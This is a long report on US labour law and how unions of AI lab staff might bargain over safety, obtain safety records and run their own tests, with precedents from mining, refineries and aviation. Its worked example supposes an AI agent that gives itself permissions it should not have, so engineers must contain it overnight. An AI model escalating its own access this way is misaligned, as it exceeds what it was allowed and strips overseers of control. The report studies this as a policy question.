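| Safety-team staffing | Arguable | Concerns workload, but also how the company spends its money |
| Right to refuse a project | Arguable | Concerns work assignments, but could block a product |
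| Union sign-off before release | Likely permissive | Concerns what the company sells and when |
| Cap on training speed | Likely permissive | Concerns investment and product development |

**Protection for staff who report bad results.** Employers have long had to bargain over limits on their power to dismiss people. A clause could bar the company from punishing an evaluator for reporting a failed test to a manager or safety committee, and let an arbitrator settle disputes. Under such a clause, OpenAI might have had to justify to an arbitrator its decision to fire the three safety researchers in October. It might still have won if it could show that they had breached confidentiality. A clause that also protected disclosures to outsiders would still concern discipline, but the company would resist it much harder.

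A union needs notice before the company automates research jobs, because it can't bargain over layoffs "at a meaningful time" if it learns about them afterwards. Whether the company must also bargain over the decision to automate is less clear. Justice Stewart would have left decisions about labour-saving machinery to management, but the Supreme Court expressly left the question of automation open in 1981. A union could argue that an AI agent doing a researcher's tasks under the same manager is much like Fibreboard's contractor. The company would answer that developing the agent took an enormous capital investment, while hiring the contractor in 1959 did not.

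The union could also point to Hollywood, where writers and actors won limits on studios' use of AI through strikes and bargaining, as Andrias notes. The Court in *Fibreboard* treated common bargaining practice as evidence that a subject suits negotiation. Stewart gave such evidence little weight, since employers may have chosen to discuss subjects they could have refused. A notice clause also has a practical problem, because research jobs may disappear task by task without a single decision to automate them. The clause would need a clear trigger, such as an AI agent taking over a type of evaluation that employees used to run.

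The comparison with nurse staffing works best for a limit on the number of evaluations per safety-team member, or a minimum number of people on call overnight. A demand that a fifth of all researchers work on safety would look more like a decision about the company's budget and direction. An important difference is that an AI company could meet a workload limit by running fewer tests, while a hospital has to care for the patients it admits. To prevent this, the union would also need a minimum amount of testing, which the company could probably refuse to discuss.

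Work assignments and discipline for refusing them are ordinary bargaining subjects. A clause that let one engineer refuse a project and move to another without punishment would have a good chance of being a mandatory bargaining subject. If the clause let the union declare a military contract off limits for everyone, the company could argue that it gave the union a veto over its business. Cases in between are harder, such as when the only six people who can do the work all refuse.

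Requiring union sign-off before release is the clearest attempt to share control of a product decision. A narrower version might fare better. It would bar the company from making evaluators sign test reports they believed were false, which concerns the evaluators' own duties and risk of discipline. The company could still release the model with someone else's signature, or none.

A union that wanted to cap training speed might compare the cap to a production quota, which the Supreme Court listed as a matter for bargaining. But a quota usually governs how much workers must produce, while the cap would govern how fast the company uses its chips. A demand to limit overtime during a training run would be an ordinary dispute about hours. The limit might slow the run a little, but the company could hire more people.

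Astral Codex Ten argues that many AI safety issues are also workplace issues, and names whistleblower protection, auditing requirements, safety-team staffing and automation. The claim is strong for whistleblower protection, fairly strong for automation and mixed for staffing. It is probably weakest for auditing, because an outside audit of a model examines the product, although a rule about whether employees may speak to the auditors would concern their own jobs.

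A company can still agree to clauses it has no duty to discuss. A union could ask Amodei and Altman to put their September pledges on outside evaluators into a contract, and might offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return. But the union could not lawfully refuse to sign a contract on pay until they agreed.

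## Can a union demand safety records and run its own tests?

A recognised union in the United States can demand safety records that bear on its members' working conditions, and can sometimes send in its own expert to take measurements. No union is known to have tried either at a frontier developer. A union that did could probably get some logs and transcripts, and perhaps a supervised test session, but it would struggle to get evaluations that concern only public safety.

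A union's rights to demand safety records and to run its own tests both follow from the employer's duty to bargain. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418 v. NLRB* (1983) that an employer must give a union the information it needs to negotiate a contract and to check that the employer is following it. Information about the pay, hours or working conditions of the people the union represents counts as relevant unless the employer proves otherwise. For other information, the union only has to show that it is probably relevant. Courts compare this standard with the one used in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. If an employer withholds relevant information without a good reason, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can find that it failed to bargain in good faith and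 order it to hand the information over.

### Chemical names and health records

In 1977 the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers wrote a form letter for its local branches to send to employers. The union had discovered sterility among workers who made pesticides, and researchers traced it to a particular chemical only after the workers noticed that they shared symptoms. According to *Workplace Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, an article in the N.Y.U. Review of Law & Social Change, 110 branches used the letter, and more than half of the companies supplied at least some of what the branches requested.

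The letter asked for figures on illness and deaths, the generic name of every substance used or produced at the plant, the results of medical and toxicological studies, and records of noise, heat and radiation. 3M and Colgate-Palmolive supplied nothing. Borden refused to give another chemical workers' union a list of the raw materials at its plant in Fremont, California.

The D.C. Circuit held that a union doesn't need to identify a particular hazard before asking for records, rejecting a Colgate manager's argument that the request was "more of a fishing expedition" than a question about a specific problem. 3M had told its union that the chemical names wouldn't help and might reveal trade secrets, and that the union should rely on the company to keep employees safe. The court rejected that last argument too, describing the idea that a union must rely on an employer's good intentions about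 health and safety as "patently fallacious". The employees worked with dangerous substances, and their contracts gave both the company and the union safety duties that the union couldn't carry out without the facts.

The companies had to disclose almost everything, though they could remove details that identified individual patients from medical records and withhold the names of substances that were trade secrets. At 3M, those names made up only a tiny fraction of the list, so the company could not use them to justify withholding the rest. The cost of collecting the data did not justify a refusal either, since the two sides could negotiate over who paid for it.

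The court upheld an order to bargain over the conditions under which the union might see the secret names. It left open what would happen if the talks failed. A company that refused to disclose the names under conditions that protected its secrets would probably break the law, but if no conditions could protect them, the NLRB might have to accept the refusal. The N.Y.U. article criticised the court for not saying whether, or how, a company must prove that something is a trade secret.

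### The fan room at Holyoke

Access to an employer's records is of little use if the employer never measured the relevant hazard. The Holyoke Water Power Company converted its Mt. Tom power plant from oil to coal in 1981 and 1982. Afterward, two large fans ran at full speed about 95 percent of the time, up from about 60 percent. The fan room was so loud that the company required ear protection. Nobody was permanently stationed there, but maintenance workers sometimes spent a full day inside. The union sent an industrial hygienist, a specialist in workplace hazards, to survey the converted plant, but the company refused to let the hygienist into the fan room.

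Before 1985, the NLRB treated a request to enter a workplace much like a request for documents. Its Holyoke decision that year adopted a stricter test, which the National Law Review quotes in an account of a later case. The board weighs the employer's property rights against the employees' right to "responsible representation". If the union has another effective way to represent its members, the employer can keep it out. Otherwise, the employer must let it in, but only for reasonable periods and without needless disruption.

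In *National Labor Relations Board v. Holyoke Water Power Company* (1985), the First Circuit agreed with the NLRB that the company's own noise measurements were inadequate. The court noted that one company study averaged employees' noise exposure as they moved around the plant over eight hours, while the union wanted to know about the fan room alone. A second study covered that room, but an employee who wasn't a hygienist carried it out after the union had filed its complaint. The position of the instrument, doors or louvers could also have affected the result.

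The union's hygienist also needed to watch people at work. One witness testified that the company's ear protectors tended to slip off when worn over hard hats, a problem that a noise meter would not have detected. The court concluded that the measurements had "an inherently subjective component", so the union could reasonably insist on its own expert. The court thought the older and newer tests led to the same result and didn't choose between them.

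### Investigations after a death

In July 1984 a miner at an ASARCO zinc mine in Tennessee apparently drove a tractor over a 30-foot drop, and he died the next day. No one saw the accident. ASARCO let local union members join the official inspection but later refused the union's requests for a visit by its hygienist, copies of the company's photographs, and the company's internal accident report. In *Asarco Incorporated Tennessee Mines Division v. National Labor Relations Board* (1986), the Sixth Circuit held that the union was entitled to the visit and the photographs but not the report. ASARCO's safety director had conceded that nobody could investigate the accident fairly and completely without going through the mine. The company had to supply the photographs even though the union might have got them from the federal mine safety agency.

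ASARCO did not have to give the union its internal report. After serious accidents, the company wrote long reviews that included speculation, criticism of people and equipment, and recommendations. The safety director testified that reviewers would leave out much of this if the union were going to read it. The court accepted that disclosure would make the reviews less frank and therefore less useful for preventing accidents. It also stressed that the union already had the facts from the inspection, the photographs and the hygienist's visit. A company that had shared none of those facts would have a weaker case for withholding its report.

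A union has also won access to a plant that used a secret process. In 1985, an explosion killed one worker and injured four at a New Jersey plant where Hercules made nitrocellulose, an ingredient of explosives, by a method its competitors didn't know. In *Hercules, Incorporated v. National Labor Relations Board* (1987), the Second Circuit upheld an order that let the union's hygienist investigate the accident, inspect the plant and test the air for toxic fumes. The union first had to sign a trade-secret agreement, as the company's employees and contractors in that area already did.

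In 2011 a 36-ton part for a mining machine crushed a crane operator at a Caterpillar factory in South Milwaukee. The company let in police and federal safety inspectors but turned away Sharon Thompson, an accident investigator from the United Steelworkers, and offered her videos of a re-enactment instead. According to the Seventh Circuit's *Caterpillar Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2015), the videos were brief, had no commentary and showed nobody under the load. The court ordered Caterpillar to give a union investigator access. The company's lawyer had admitted that a visit would do "no actual harm", and customers, politicians and high school students had toured the same workshop without signing confidentiality agreements.

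Caterpillar also argued that the local union had taken part in the company's investigation. A union member had operated the crane in the re-enactment, but the court found that he was there as an employee following instructions, not as the union's observer.

Judge Manion agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had made access sound too easy to get. In his view, an employer has a right to exclude outsiders even when a visit would not burden it, so a union must always show that other sources of information are inadequate. An AI company opposing a union's visit would probably cite his opinion often.

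### Detroit Edison and secret test questions

Detroit Edison, a power company, used psychological aptitude tests to decide which employees were eligible for promotion. Their union asked for the questions, the answer sheets and the employees' scores, and the NLRB ordered the company to hand them over. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, the company's lawyer objected that general disclosure "ruins the validity of the test". He accepted that a very suspect test should go to a psychologist chosen by the union.

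The justices sided with the company in 1979 by five votes to four, as Ballotpedia's *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* records. They held that the NLRB's order did too little to keep the tests secret, and that the company could ask for each employee's consent before releasing a score. The Sixth Circuit then refused to enforce the part of the order that required delivery "directly to the Union", in *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company* (1979). Under the justices' ruling, the NLRB must weigh a company's legitimate reason for secrecy, which will sometimes but not always justify withholding a confidential document.

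### A request to an AI developer

Suppose a recognised union represents 60 evaluators and on-call engineers at a frontier developer. The company uses an AI agent to maintain its internal computer systems. One night the agent gives itself permissions it should not have, and three engineers work until morning to contain it. The company later disciplines one of them for reacting too slowly. The union asks for:

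1. transcripts of the evaluations that its members read in the past three months, many of which contain violent material
2. the agent's logs and alerts for that night, and for every other night this year when it caused a call-out
3. a one-day session in which the union's own expert tests the agent on the company's computers, with an employee watching, to find out how many alerts it sets off and whether three people can check them all

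The company would have a weak argument if it replied that these records concern a product and not working conditions. The transcripts show what evaluators have to read, and the logs are relevant to night work and to whether the discipline was fair. In February 2026 the NLRB ruled that the phone company Qwest should have given unions information from a management handbook on assessing technicians' performance, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Lumen Subsidiary Wins Mixed NLRB Ruling on Information Requests* (2026). Records that a manager used to judge an engineer's response to an alert seem at least as relevant.

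The same reply would be strong if the union asked whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company probably has no duty to bargain over that danger to the public, so the union would have to connect the results to its members' jobs. A contract could provide that connection. If the company had agreed to run certain tests before every release, the union could probably demand the results to check that the company was complying, even though the union couldn't have forced it to discuss the clause.

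#### Trade secrets and access for outsiders

The trade-secret objection is only partly convincing. A transcript could reveal how the company trains its models, and the company could reasonably withhold or black out those passages. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR. But after the 3M case, a company can't refuse to share a whole set of logs because it contains a few secrets. It has to disclose what it can and bargain over the rest.

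The union would almost certainly have to sign a confidentiality agreement. After a second explosion at the Hercules plant, the union asked for access again, but the two sides could not agree. The company said the union had been reluctant to sign such an agreement, and this time the NLRB dismissed the complaint. A union with members at several AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, might also need to appoint an expert who deals with only one of them. The Second Circuit had earlier let an employer refuse to bargain with a panel that included an official who represented a competitor's workers, after the unions turned down a secrecy agreement.

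OpenAI and Anthropic already let in outside evaluators. This would help a union, because the NLRB gives less weight to an employer's wish to keep a union out if the employer has let in other third parties. Unlike the high school students who visited Caterpillar without signing anything, however, the evaluators work under detailed restrictions. The evaluators' access suggests that a company can protect its secrets during a visit, but a union would have to accept similar restrictions to benefit from this argument.

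#### The security of model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and someone who copied them could run the model without the company's permission. That risk would be a very good reason to refuse the union a copy of the model, but it is a poor reason to refuse a supervised session, because people can question a model and observe what it does without access to its weights, as customers do every day. A company that had already let outsiders test its systems on site, as OpenAI did in the summer, would need to explain why the union's expert posed a greater risk.

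The company could argue more strongly by offering to run the union's tests itself and share the results. Under Holyoke, it can keep the union's expert out if this is an effective alternative. The union would answer that tests of an AI agent, like noise readings, depend on the setup. The wording of the instructions, the tools the agent can use and the number of attempts could all change the result. The expert might also want to see how engineers handle the alerts overnight. A judge who shared Manion's view might still decide that the expert could watch by video while company engineers followed the union's instructions.

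A union's request to run its own tests shouldn't fail just because its members already run evaluations as part of their jobs, as the company might argue. Those members test what managers tell them to test. Similarly, the crane operator at Caterpillar took part in a re-enactment that the company had planned. At ASARCO, the union got its own hygienist into the mine even though local members had been on the official inspection.

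#### Hazardous content and spoiled tests

Some transcripts might contain working code for a cyberattack or instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The company would have a strong case for withholding those passages, because each extra copy increases the chance of a leak. None of the leading cases involved documents that were themselves dangerous, but the NLRB would probably weigh the danger as it weighs other reasons for confidentiality. The company could let a qualified expert read the transcripts in a secure room. It would have no similar reason to withhold the time of an alert or the number of hours an evaluator spent reading violent material.

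The company's strongest objection is probably that disclosure would spoil its tests. AI developers keep some evaluation questions secret because a model that has seen the questions and answers during training can get a high score from memory. If transcripts leaked online and ended up in training data, the company might have to write a new test. Detroit Edison had much the same concern about its aptitude tests, and a similar compromise might work. An independent expert could read the questions and tell the union whether the test was any good, or the company could release transcripts from tests it no longer used.

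The part of the Detroit Edison ruling about scores would help the company much less, because it protected employees' privacy, and an AI model's overall score doesn't reveal anyone's aptitude. The incident logs might identify colleagues, but the company could remove names where they didn't matter, as employers could with medical data in the 3M case.

If the union also asked for the company's internal review of the incident, the company would have good reason to refuse under ASARCO. The union would have a much better claim to the raw logs than to an engineer's frank opinion of what went wrong. Not getting the review would be a real loss for a union at an AI developer, because millions of lines of logs may be hard to understand without the analysis.

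### What the NLRB has changed

On 23 September 2026, the NLRB made it easier for employers to withhold some internal investigations from unions. In a case involving the Michigan Education Association, a union had asked its employer for reports on workplace investigations by outside lawyers. The board held that an employer never has to disclose information covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. According to the National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for September 2026* (2026), this applies however much the union needs the information, and the employer doesn't have to offer a compromise.

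AI companies now have an extra reason to put lawyers in charge of incident reviews. The employer still has to show that a document is privileged, which would probably be hard for logs that its computers recorded before any lawyer got involved. Law360's *NLRB Privilege Ruling Could Shift Fights Over Info Requests* reports that experts expect more disputes over privilege claims.

As of early December 2026, no known decision had overturned Holyoke or the basic duty to supply information. In May the NLRB (2026) found that AT&T's California phone company and an employer in Puerto Rico had broken the law by refusing information requests or delaying their responses. In the AT&T case, board member Scott Mayer wrote that the board should reconsider the precedent behind the decision, though the board's summary doesn't identify that precedent.

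Republicans have held a three-to-one majority on the board since August, which by the board's usual practice is enough to overturn precedents. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) predicts that the majority will concentrate on decisions from the Biden years. Holyoke is much older, so it is a less obvious target. A more immediate problem for a union may be the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, who decides which complaints to prosecute. If she declines to pursue a union's complaint about missing records, the union can't ask a court to review her decision.

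Even a successful complaint can take years. The union at 3M sent its letter in October 1977, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in June 1983, but the parties still had to negotiate over trade secrets. The Steelworkers waited four years for the Caterpillar ruling. An AI developer might replace the agent in the worked example several times in that time. Caterpillar argued that the delay had made its dispute pointless, but the Seventh Circuit disagreed, partly because the company could otherwise turn away the union's investigator after the next accident. A union at an AI company might therefore win access to a later agent, even if the company had long since retired the one the union asked to test.

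## How do miners, refinery workers and factory workers share in testing?

Unionised coal miners in the United States have a contract that lets a committee of miners inspect any part of the mine and clear everyone out of an area it believes is about to become deadly. Refinery workers in California sit on the teams that study what could go wrong in a plant. In rubber and car factories, unions got employers to pay universities to investigate what workers were breathing.

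### The coal miners' safety committee

In September 2025 the United Mine Workers of America (UMWA) announced five-year contracts for more than 2,000 members in West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, according to WAJR's *UMWA announces new contracts with ACNR and Iron Senergy* (2025). The *2025 Coal Wage Agreement* (2025), which appears to be the text of those contracts, provides for a Mine Health and Safety Committee at every mine. The local union picks the committee from miners at that mine with suitable experience or training. The union and the employer jointly fund a safety course for committee members, and the employer pays their normal wages while they attend.

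The committee may inspect any portion of the mine, as well as its surface buildings, dams and waste heaps. It must give the employer enough notice to send someone along, but can go alone if the employer sends no one. At least once every two months, it inspects the whole mine with management, and the employer pays each member for one shift. The employer also pays members for up to two hours at a monthly safety meeting, and for investigating explosions, disasters and deaths. The contract doesn't require the employer to pay for extra inspections, which probably limits how many the committee makes.

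The employer and the committee exchange copies of their inspection reports. Each month the employer gives the committee a list of all accidents it has reported to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines. The committee also gets ten days to comment on the mine's plans for ventilation, roof support and emergencies before the employer submits them for approval, but the employer can submit them unchanged.

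The committee has much more power in an emergency. Normally it reports a hazard and recommends a remedy. If it believes a danger is imminent and recommends removing everyone from the area, the employer "is required to follow the Committee's recommendation" immediately. No inspector or arbitrator has to agree first. The same contract leaves management of the mine "vested exclusively in the Employer", so the committee can't decide where to dig or how much coal to produce.

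An employer that thinks the committee acted "arbitrarily and capriciously" in closing an area can seek to remove one member or all of them. If the committee objects, an arbitrator decides, and the accused members can keep their seats until then. A member who loses the case leaves the committee but keeps their job, because the contract forbids the employer to suspend or fire anyone for official actions as a committee member. The "arbitrarily and capriciously" standard also seems to allow for honest mistakes. A committee that emptied a tunnel because of a worrying gas reading would have a good defence even if the instrument was faulty.

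Miners have long had this power. The *2011 UMWA and BCOA National Agreement* (2011) contains the same clause, and the Third Circuit's *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corporation v. United Mine Workers of America* (1975) quotes a nearly identical one from the 1971 national agreement. It is unclear how often committees use the power, but employers have kept signing contracts that include the clause for more than fifty years, which suggests that they can tolerate it.

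### When one miner refuses

A single miner can also refuse a task that looks abnormally and immediately dangerous, beyond the normal hazards of mining. The *2025 Coal Wage Agreement* sets out what happens next:

1. The miner tells the supervisor what the danger is and gives the facts behind that belief, without having to cite any law.
2. If the supervisor disagrees, the miner can leave the task. Management assigns other available work, at the higher of the two jobs' pay rates.
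3. Within four hours, at least one committee member examines the conditions with management. If they agree that the danger doesn't exist, the miner goes back.
4. If they disagree and the dispute concerns mine safety law, a federal or state inspector comes immediately. Both sides follow the inspector's findings but can appeal.
5. The miner can file a written grievance over anything still unsettled.

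In the mine, someone looks at the problem before the end of the shift, and the employer may discipline a miner who acted in bad faith only after the joint examination in step 3. Workers without such a contract are in a much weaker position. The NLRA can protect workers who jointly refuse unsafe work, but the National COSH Network's *Health and Safety and the National Labor Relations Act* warns that the NLRB can take years to settle such a case.

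An AI company could quite easily copy the four-hour review for its on-call engineers, but it would need to change the wording. The miner's right covers conditions that are dangerous "to himself", so the same clause would not protect an engineer who feared that an agent was about to break into another company's computers.

### Miners without a union

The federal Mine Act of 1977 gives miners a second set of rights, which don't depend on a contract. The main ones appear in the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*. Federal inspectors must examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice, without warning the operator. The miners can authorise a representative to accompany the inspector and join the meetings before and after the inspection. If that representative works at the mine, the operator must pay their usual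 wages for the time.

Miners can also call in an inspector. A miners' representative with reasonable grounds to believe there is a violation or an imminent danger can send the agency a signed notice, and the agency must make a special inspection as soon as possible. At a mine without a representative, any miner can do this. The operator gets a copy of the notice without the names. If the inspector finds nothing wrong, the agency must explain this in writing to whoever complained.

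The Act also calls for regulations that let miners or their representatives observe the monitoring of toxic substances and see the records. This is stronger than an ordinary information right, because a miner who watches dust sampling can tell whether the instrument is in a sensible place.

Miners don't need a union to name a representative. Any person or organisation that represents two or more miners can use MSHA's *Representative of Miners Designation Form* (2015). The miners don't need an election, majority support or the mine operator's approval.

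Kerr-McGee, a coal company, fought this rule in court. In July 1990, seven miners at its non-union Jacobs Ranch Mine in Wyoming named the UMWA and two of the union's employees as their representatives. One of the two had moved to Wyoming to organise miners in the area. The regulations required the company to post the form on its notice board, but it refused and argued that a union needed majority support before it could represent miners in this way.

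The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Kerr-McGee Coal Corporation v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (1994). It noted that outsiders may have expertise that the miners lack, may recognise problems they have seen at other mines, and don't have to fear pressure from the employer. The union's hope of recruiting members did not disqualify it, but it could lose the role if it used inspections to recruit or to steal confidential records. Kerr-McGee had also warned that miners might name a competitor or a customer as their representative. The court thought this concern had some merit but did not think its ruling would necessarily allow such a choice.

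The court deferred to the government's reading of the Act under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. This weakens the decision, and another operator might try the same argument. The regulations were still in place in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Representative of Miners*.

The representative can't bargain over pay or order anyone out of the mine, and may lose access during a strike. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which hears disputes under the Act, decided that strikers at Cyprus Empire were not "miners" while they were out, so their representative had no right to accompany the inspector. Some operators have also refused to cooperate. At Benjamin Coal in Pennsylvania, the company's president ordered two UMWA representatives off the property during an inspection, and a judge later affirmed the citations against the company (FMSHRC (1987)).

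This arrangement would appeal to AI staff because two people could start using it without winning union recognition. But most of its value comes from the inspector, and the staff's representative would have no inspector to accompany, because no American law sends a federal official to test a frontier developer's models several times a year.

### A place on the refinery's hazard team

An explosion at a refinery can kill nearby residents as well as workers. This makes refineries a closer comparison than mines for AI developers, where most of the possible victims are outside the company.

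The federal process-safety standard covers refineries and other plants that handle dangerous chemicals. The standard and California's version of it both require employers to consult workers, according to the United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management*. One lawyer told refiners that consulting workers only means letting them review and comment on proposals. Kim Nibarger, who led the union's oil bargaining, said that workers are supposed to help develop the procedures, and that California's rules require more than management "telling" them what will happen.

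California tightened its own rule after a chemical release and fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery on 6 August 2012. State inspectors cited Chevron for 17 violations, nine of them wilful, according to *OSHA, Chevron Reach Settlement After Richmond Refinery Fire*. CalChamber Alert's *Oil Refineries Focus of New Process Safety Management Regulation* (2017) reports that a working group convened by the governor's office recommended changes to refinery safety. BlueGreen Alliance's *After Five-Year Effort, California Adopts the Nation’s Strongest Refinery Safety Regulations* (2017) reports that unions and environmental groups campaigned for almost five years, and that the state's standards board approved the new rule unanimously on 18 May 2017.

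The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* requires employers to carry out a process hazard analysis, a structured study of how a process could fail. The team doing the analysis might ask what would happen if a pump stopped or a valve stuck open, how likely that is, and which safeguards would still work. The employer has to repeat the analysis at least every five years.

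The team must include at least one operating employee who works in the unit or trains people there, and who knows the process being studied. The employer must keep the team's report for as long as the process exists and make it available in the work area for anyone who works there to read. The rule also appears to give workers a part in incident investigations. A California Senate fact sheet says a 2026 bill draws on the rule's existing language about participation, and the California Legislature's analysis describes the bill as covering every element of process safety.

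An equivalent rule at an AI developer would put an engineer who responds to an agent's alarms on the team that evaluates the agent before release. The engineer might know, for instance, that people ignore a certain alert because it goes off forty times a night. But the refinery's management still organises the analysis, whereas a coal mine's committee can inspect on its own. A worker management picked for the team would be in much the same position as the crane operator in Caterpillar's re-enactment.

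Partly for this reason, it matters who represents the workers. Under the 2017 rule, the "employee representative" comes from the union if there is one. Otherwise, the employees designate someone. The definition is deliberately broad and can include the international union, so workers can bring in a specialist who has seen many other refineries.

### Who can shut down a refinery

Under the California rule, a refinery's operating procedures must give the "qualified operator" the authority to shut down a process, partly or completely. This is someone whom the employer has designated and who has finished the required training. Other workers have less power. The California Legislature's analysis of the 2026 bill describes the arrangement in more detail:

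| Who | What they may do |
|---|---|
| Any employee, including a contractor's | Refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm |
| Any employee, including a contractor's | Recommend that the operator in charge shut down a process |
| Qualified operator in charge of the unit | Shut down the process, partly or completely |

According to the Senate fact sheet, the stop-work procedures in the bill also go back to the 2017 rule. The final decision to shut down therefore belongs to a person at the controls, whereas in a coal mine it belongs to a committee that the union selects. The difference makes sense because miners can usually leave a tunnel quickly, while shutting a refinery unit down the wrong way may cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Stopping an AI evaluation is usually more like leaving the tunnel, although cutting off an agent halfway through a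 change to live computer systems could also do damage.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, enforces these rights by inspecting refineries and issuing citations and fines. Workers don't need a contract or an arbitrator to benefit, but they depend on the agency's willingness to act.

### The fight over California's rule

The 2017 rule was still in force in August 2026, but the state had proposed to weaken it. The Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, sued in state and federal court on 9 July 2019. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations's record of the rulemaking, the association dropped both cases in September 2024 after settling with the regulators. Under that settlement, Cal/OSHA began amending the rule, as it explains in *Process Safety Management Standards Rulemaking Advisory Meetings*.

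The United Steelworkers had joined the lawsuits as an intervenor, an outside party the court allows to take part. The negotiators still left the union out of the settlement talks, according to Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries*. Critics told the outlet that the changes would require safety analyses in fewer situations and give managers more discretion over how to fix problems.

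One proposed change would require an employee representative to be an employee who is on site and qualified for the task (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2025). The union or the employees would still choose that person, but they could apparently no longer choose a specialist from the union's national staff. The industry could argue that someone who works at the refinery knows it better. But as the court in the Kerr-McGee case pointed out, an outsider doesn't have to worry about the employer.

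The standards board held a public hearing on 15 January 2026. By July the state had not filed a final version, and the official text in August still had the broad definition. LAist reported that union-backed lawmakers tried to put the existing protections into statute through Senate Bill 966, which the industry opposed. According to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), an Assembly member had the bill moved to the inactive file on 31 August, so it did not become law that day.

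The refinery workers could therefore still lose some of their rights through a settlement they had no say in.

### Factories and university research

Most American factories come under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which gives workers fewer rights than miners have. According to Open Casebook's *Rights of Workers*, factory workers can request an inspection and have a representative accompany the inspector, but the employer doesn't have to pay for the representative's time. Employers must keep any records of workers' exposure to harmful substances for 30 years and show them to workers who ask, but this rule doesn't require anyone to measure exposure.

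Workers facing a poorly understood hazard can ask a federal research institute, NIOSH, to investigate. This comes closer to a testing right, because the investigators don't work for the employer. But the institute's funding was under threat in mid-2025, and a visit to one factory may not reveal a disease that takes decades to develop. To look for such a disease, researchers need the job and death records of thousands of people, which they usually can't get unless the employer cooperates.

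Some unions bargained for that cooperation. In 1970 the United Rubber Workers negotiated contracts that required tyre companies to pay into a research fund, based on the hours their employees worked. Researchers at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, rather than the companies, ran the studies.

The United Auto Workers and General Motors later funded a large study of metalworking fluids, the oils and water-based liquids that cool metal while machines cut it. Ellen Eisen and colleagues at Harvard followed more than 46,000 hourly workers from three Michigan plants. They used job histories and air measurements to estimate workers' exposure to each kind of fluid, then compared deaths across exposure levels. Their first results, published in 1992, linked some fluids to certain cancers. In a follow-up two years later, exposure to undiluted mineral oils was associated with nearly twice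 the risk of cancer of the larynx. A study like this can't rule out every other cause, but its size made chance a less likely explanation.

The union used the findings to ask the federal government for a much stricter exposure limit. In 1998 NIOSH recommended a limit about a tenth of the legal one for oil mist, but the agency that sets binding limits eventually decided not to issue a new standard. Anyone could read the published results, including workers at other companies. Neither the researchers nor the union could use the results to stop a machine, and disputes over what to do next went back to bargaining or the government.

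### What came first

In all three industries the employer pays for much of the testing, and workers can see at least some of the results without relying on a manager's summary. Someone from outside the company also takes part, whether an arbitrator, a government inspector or a university researcher.

The miners needed a strong union to win their contract, and their legal rights came after an explosion killed 78 men at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968. Congress passed the first version of the present Mine Act the next year. California already had a refinery safety law from 1990, and unions used the Richmond fire to demand a stricter rule. The rubber and car workers needed neither a new law nor a dramatic accident, but their unions could bargain with whole companies and, if necessary, shut down their factories.

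## How do pilots and railway workers share in monitoring and incident reporting?

Pilots' unions in the United States help run a system that analyses data from routine flights, and a union representative is usually the only person who can find out which crew was flying. Airline staff can also report their own mistakes to a committee that includes their union, and some railways have a similar arrangement. These arrangements let workers' representatives keep track of how dangerous equipment behaves in use, which is close to a monitoring right. Unlike the coal miners' safety committee, none of these bodies can order people to stop work.

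### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Airlines call the first system Flight Operational Quality Assurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, doesn't require them to have it. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance that the FAA still listed as active in May 2026, describes how a programme works:

1. Sensors on the aircraft measure things such as speed, altitude, engine power and the position of the flaps. A recorder stores the readings, sometimes for more than 2,000 variables.
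2. Maintenance staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits it wirelessly.
3. Software hides anything that could identify the crew and compares the readings with limits that the airline has set. It might flag every turn in which the aircraft banked more than 45 degrees, and mark 60 degrees or more as a higher risk.
4. An analyst checks whether each flagged event is genuine. Faulty sensors cause false alarms, and so do some normal manoeuvres, such as a sidestep to a parallel runway.
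5. A monitoring team of airline staff and pilots' representatives reviews the events. If the team needs to know more about one of them, it can ask the gatekeeper to contact the crew.
6. The team recommends changes to training, procedures or equipment, and later checks whether they worked.

The gatekeeper is typically a working airline captain chosen by the pilots' union. Nobody can question an individual pilot about an event unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper normally does the questioning. A captain who made a steep turn hears about it from a fellow pilot instead of a manager. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes this as the key to the system. In the FAA's sample plan, the gatekeeper can identify the crew for only seven days, after which the airline permanently removes the identifying details.

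The sample plan also includes a promise that no pilot will be disciplined because of the programme's data. An airline with a pilots' union puts this promise into an agreement with the union. Similarly, under a 2001 rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, the FAA won't use data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In the 1990s, the main obstacle to starting these programmes at the big American airlines was fear of discipline and of the data reaching the press.

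Flight data is still useful with the names removed. The FAA says that combined data has been more useful than data from single flights for finding the causes of recurring problems. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, the cause is probably something about that airport, and who was flying matters little. If only one type does, the airline can look at that aircraft or how its pilots are trained.

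The union can see trends as they develop, and under the guidance the airline should get the union's approval before giving data to outsiders. The regulator, the FAA, sees less than the union. Its officials get summaries without names, usually at quarterly meetings on the airline's premises. If the airline ignores a dangerous trend, the FAA can withdraw its approval of the programme, and the airline then loses its protection from penalties. But the airline can also end the programme at any time.

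### A committee for honest mistakes

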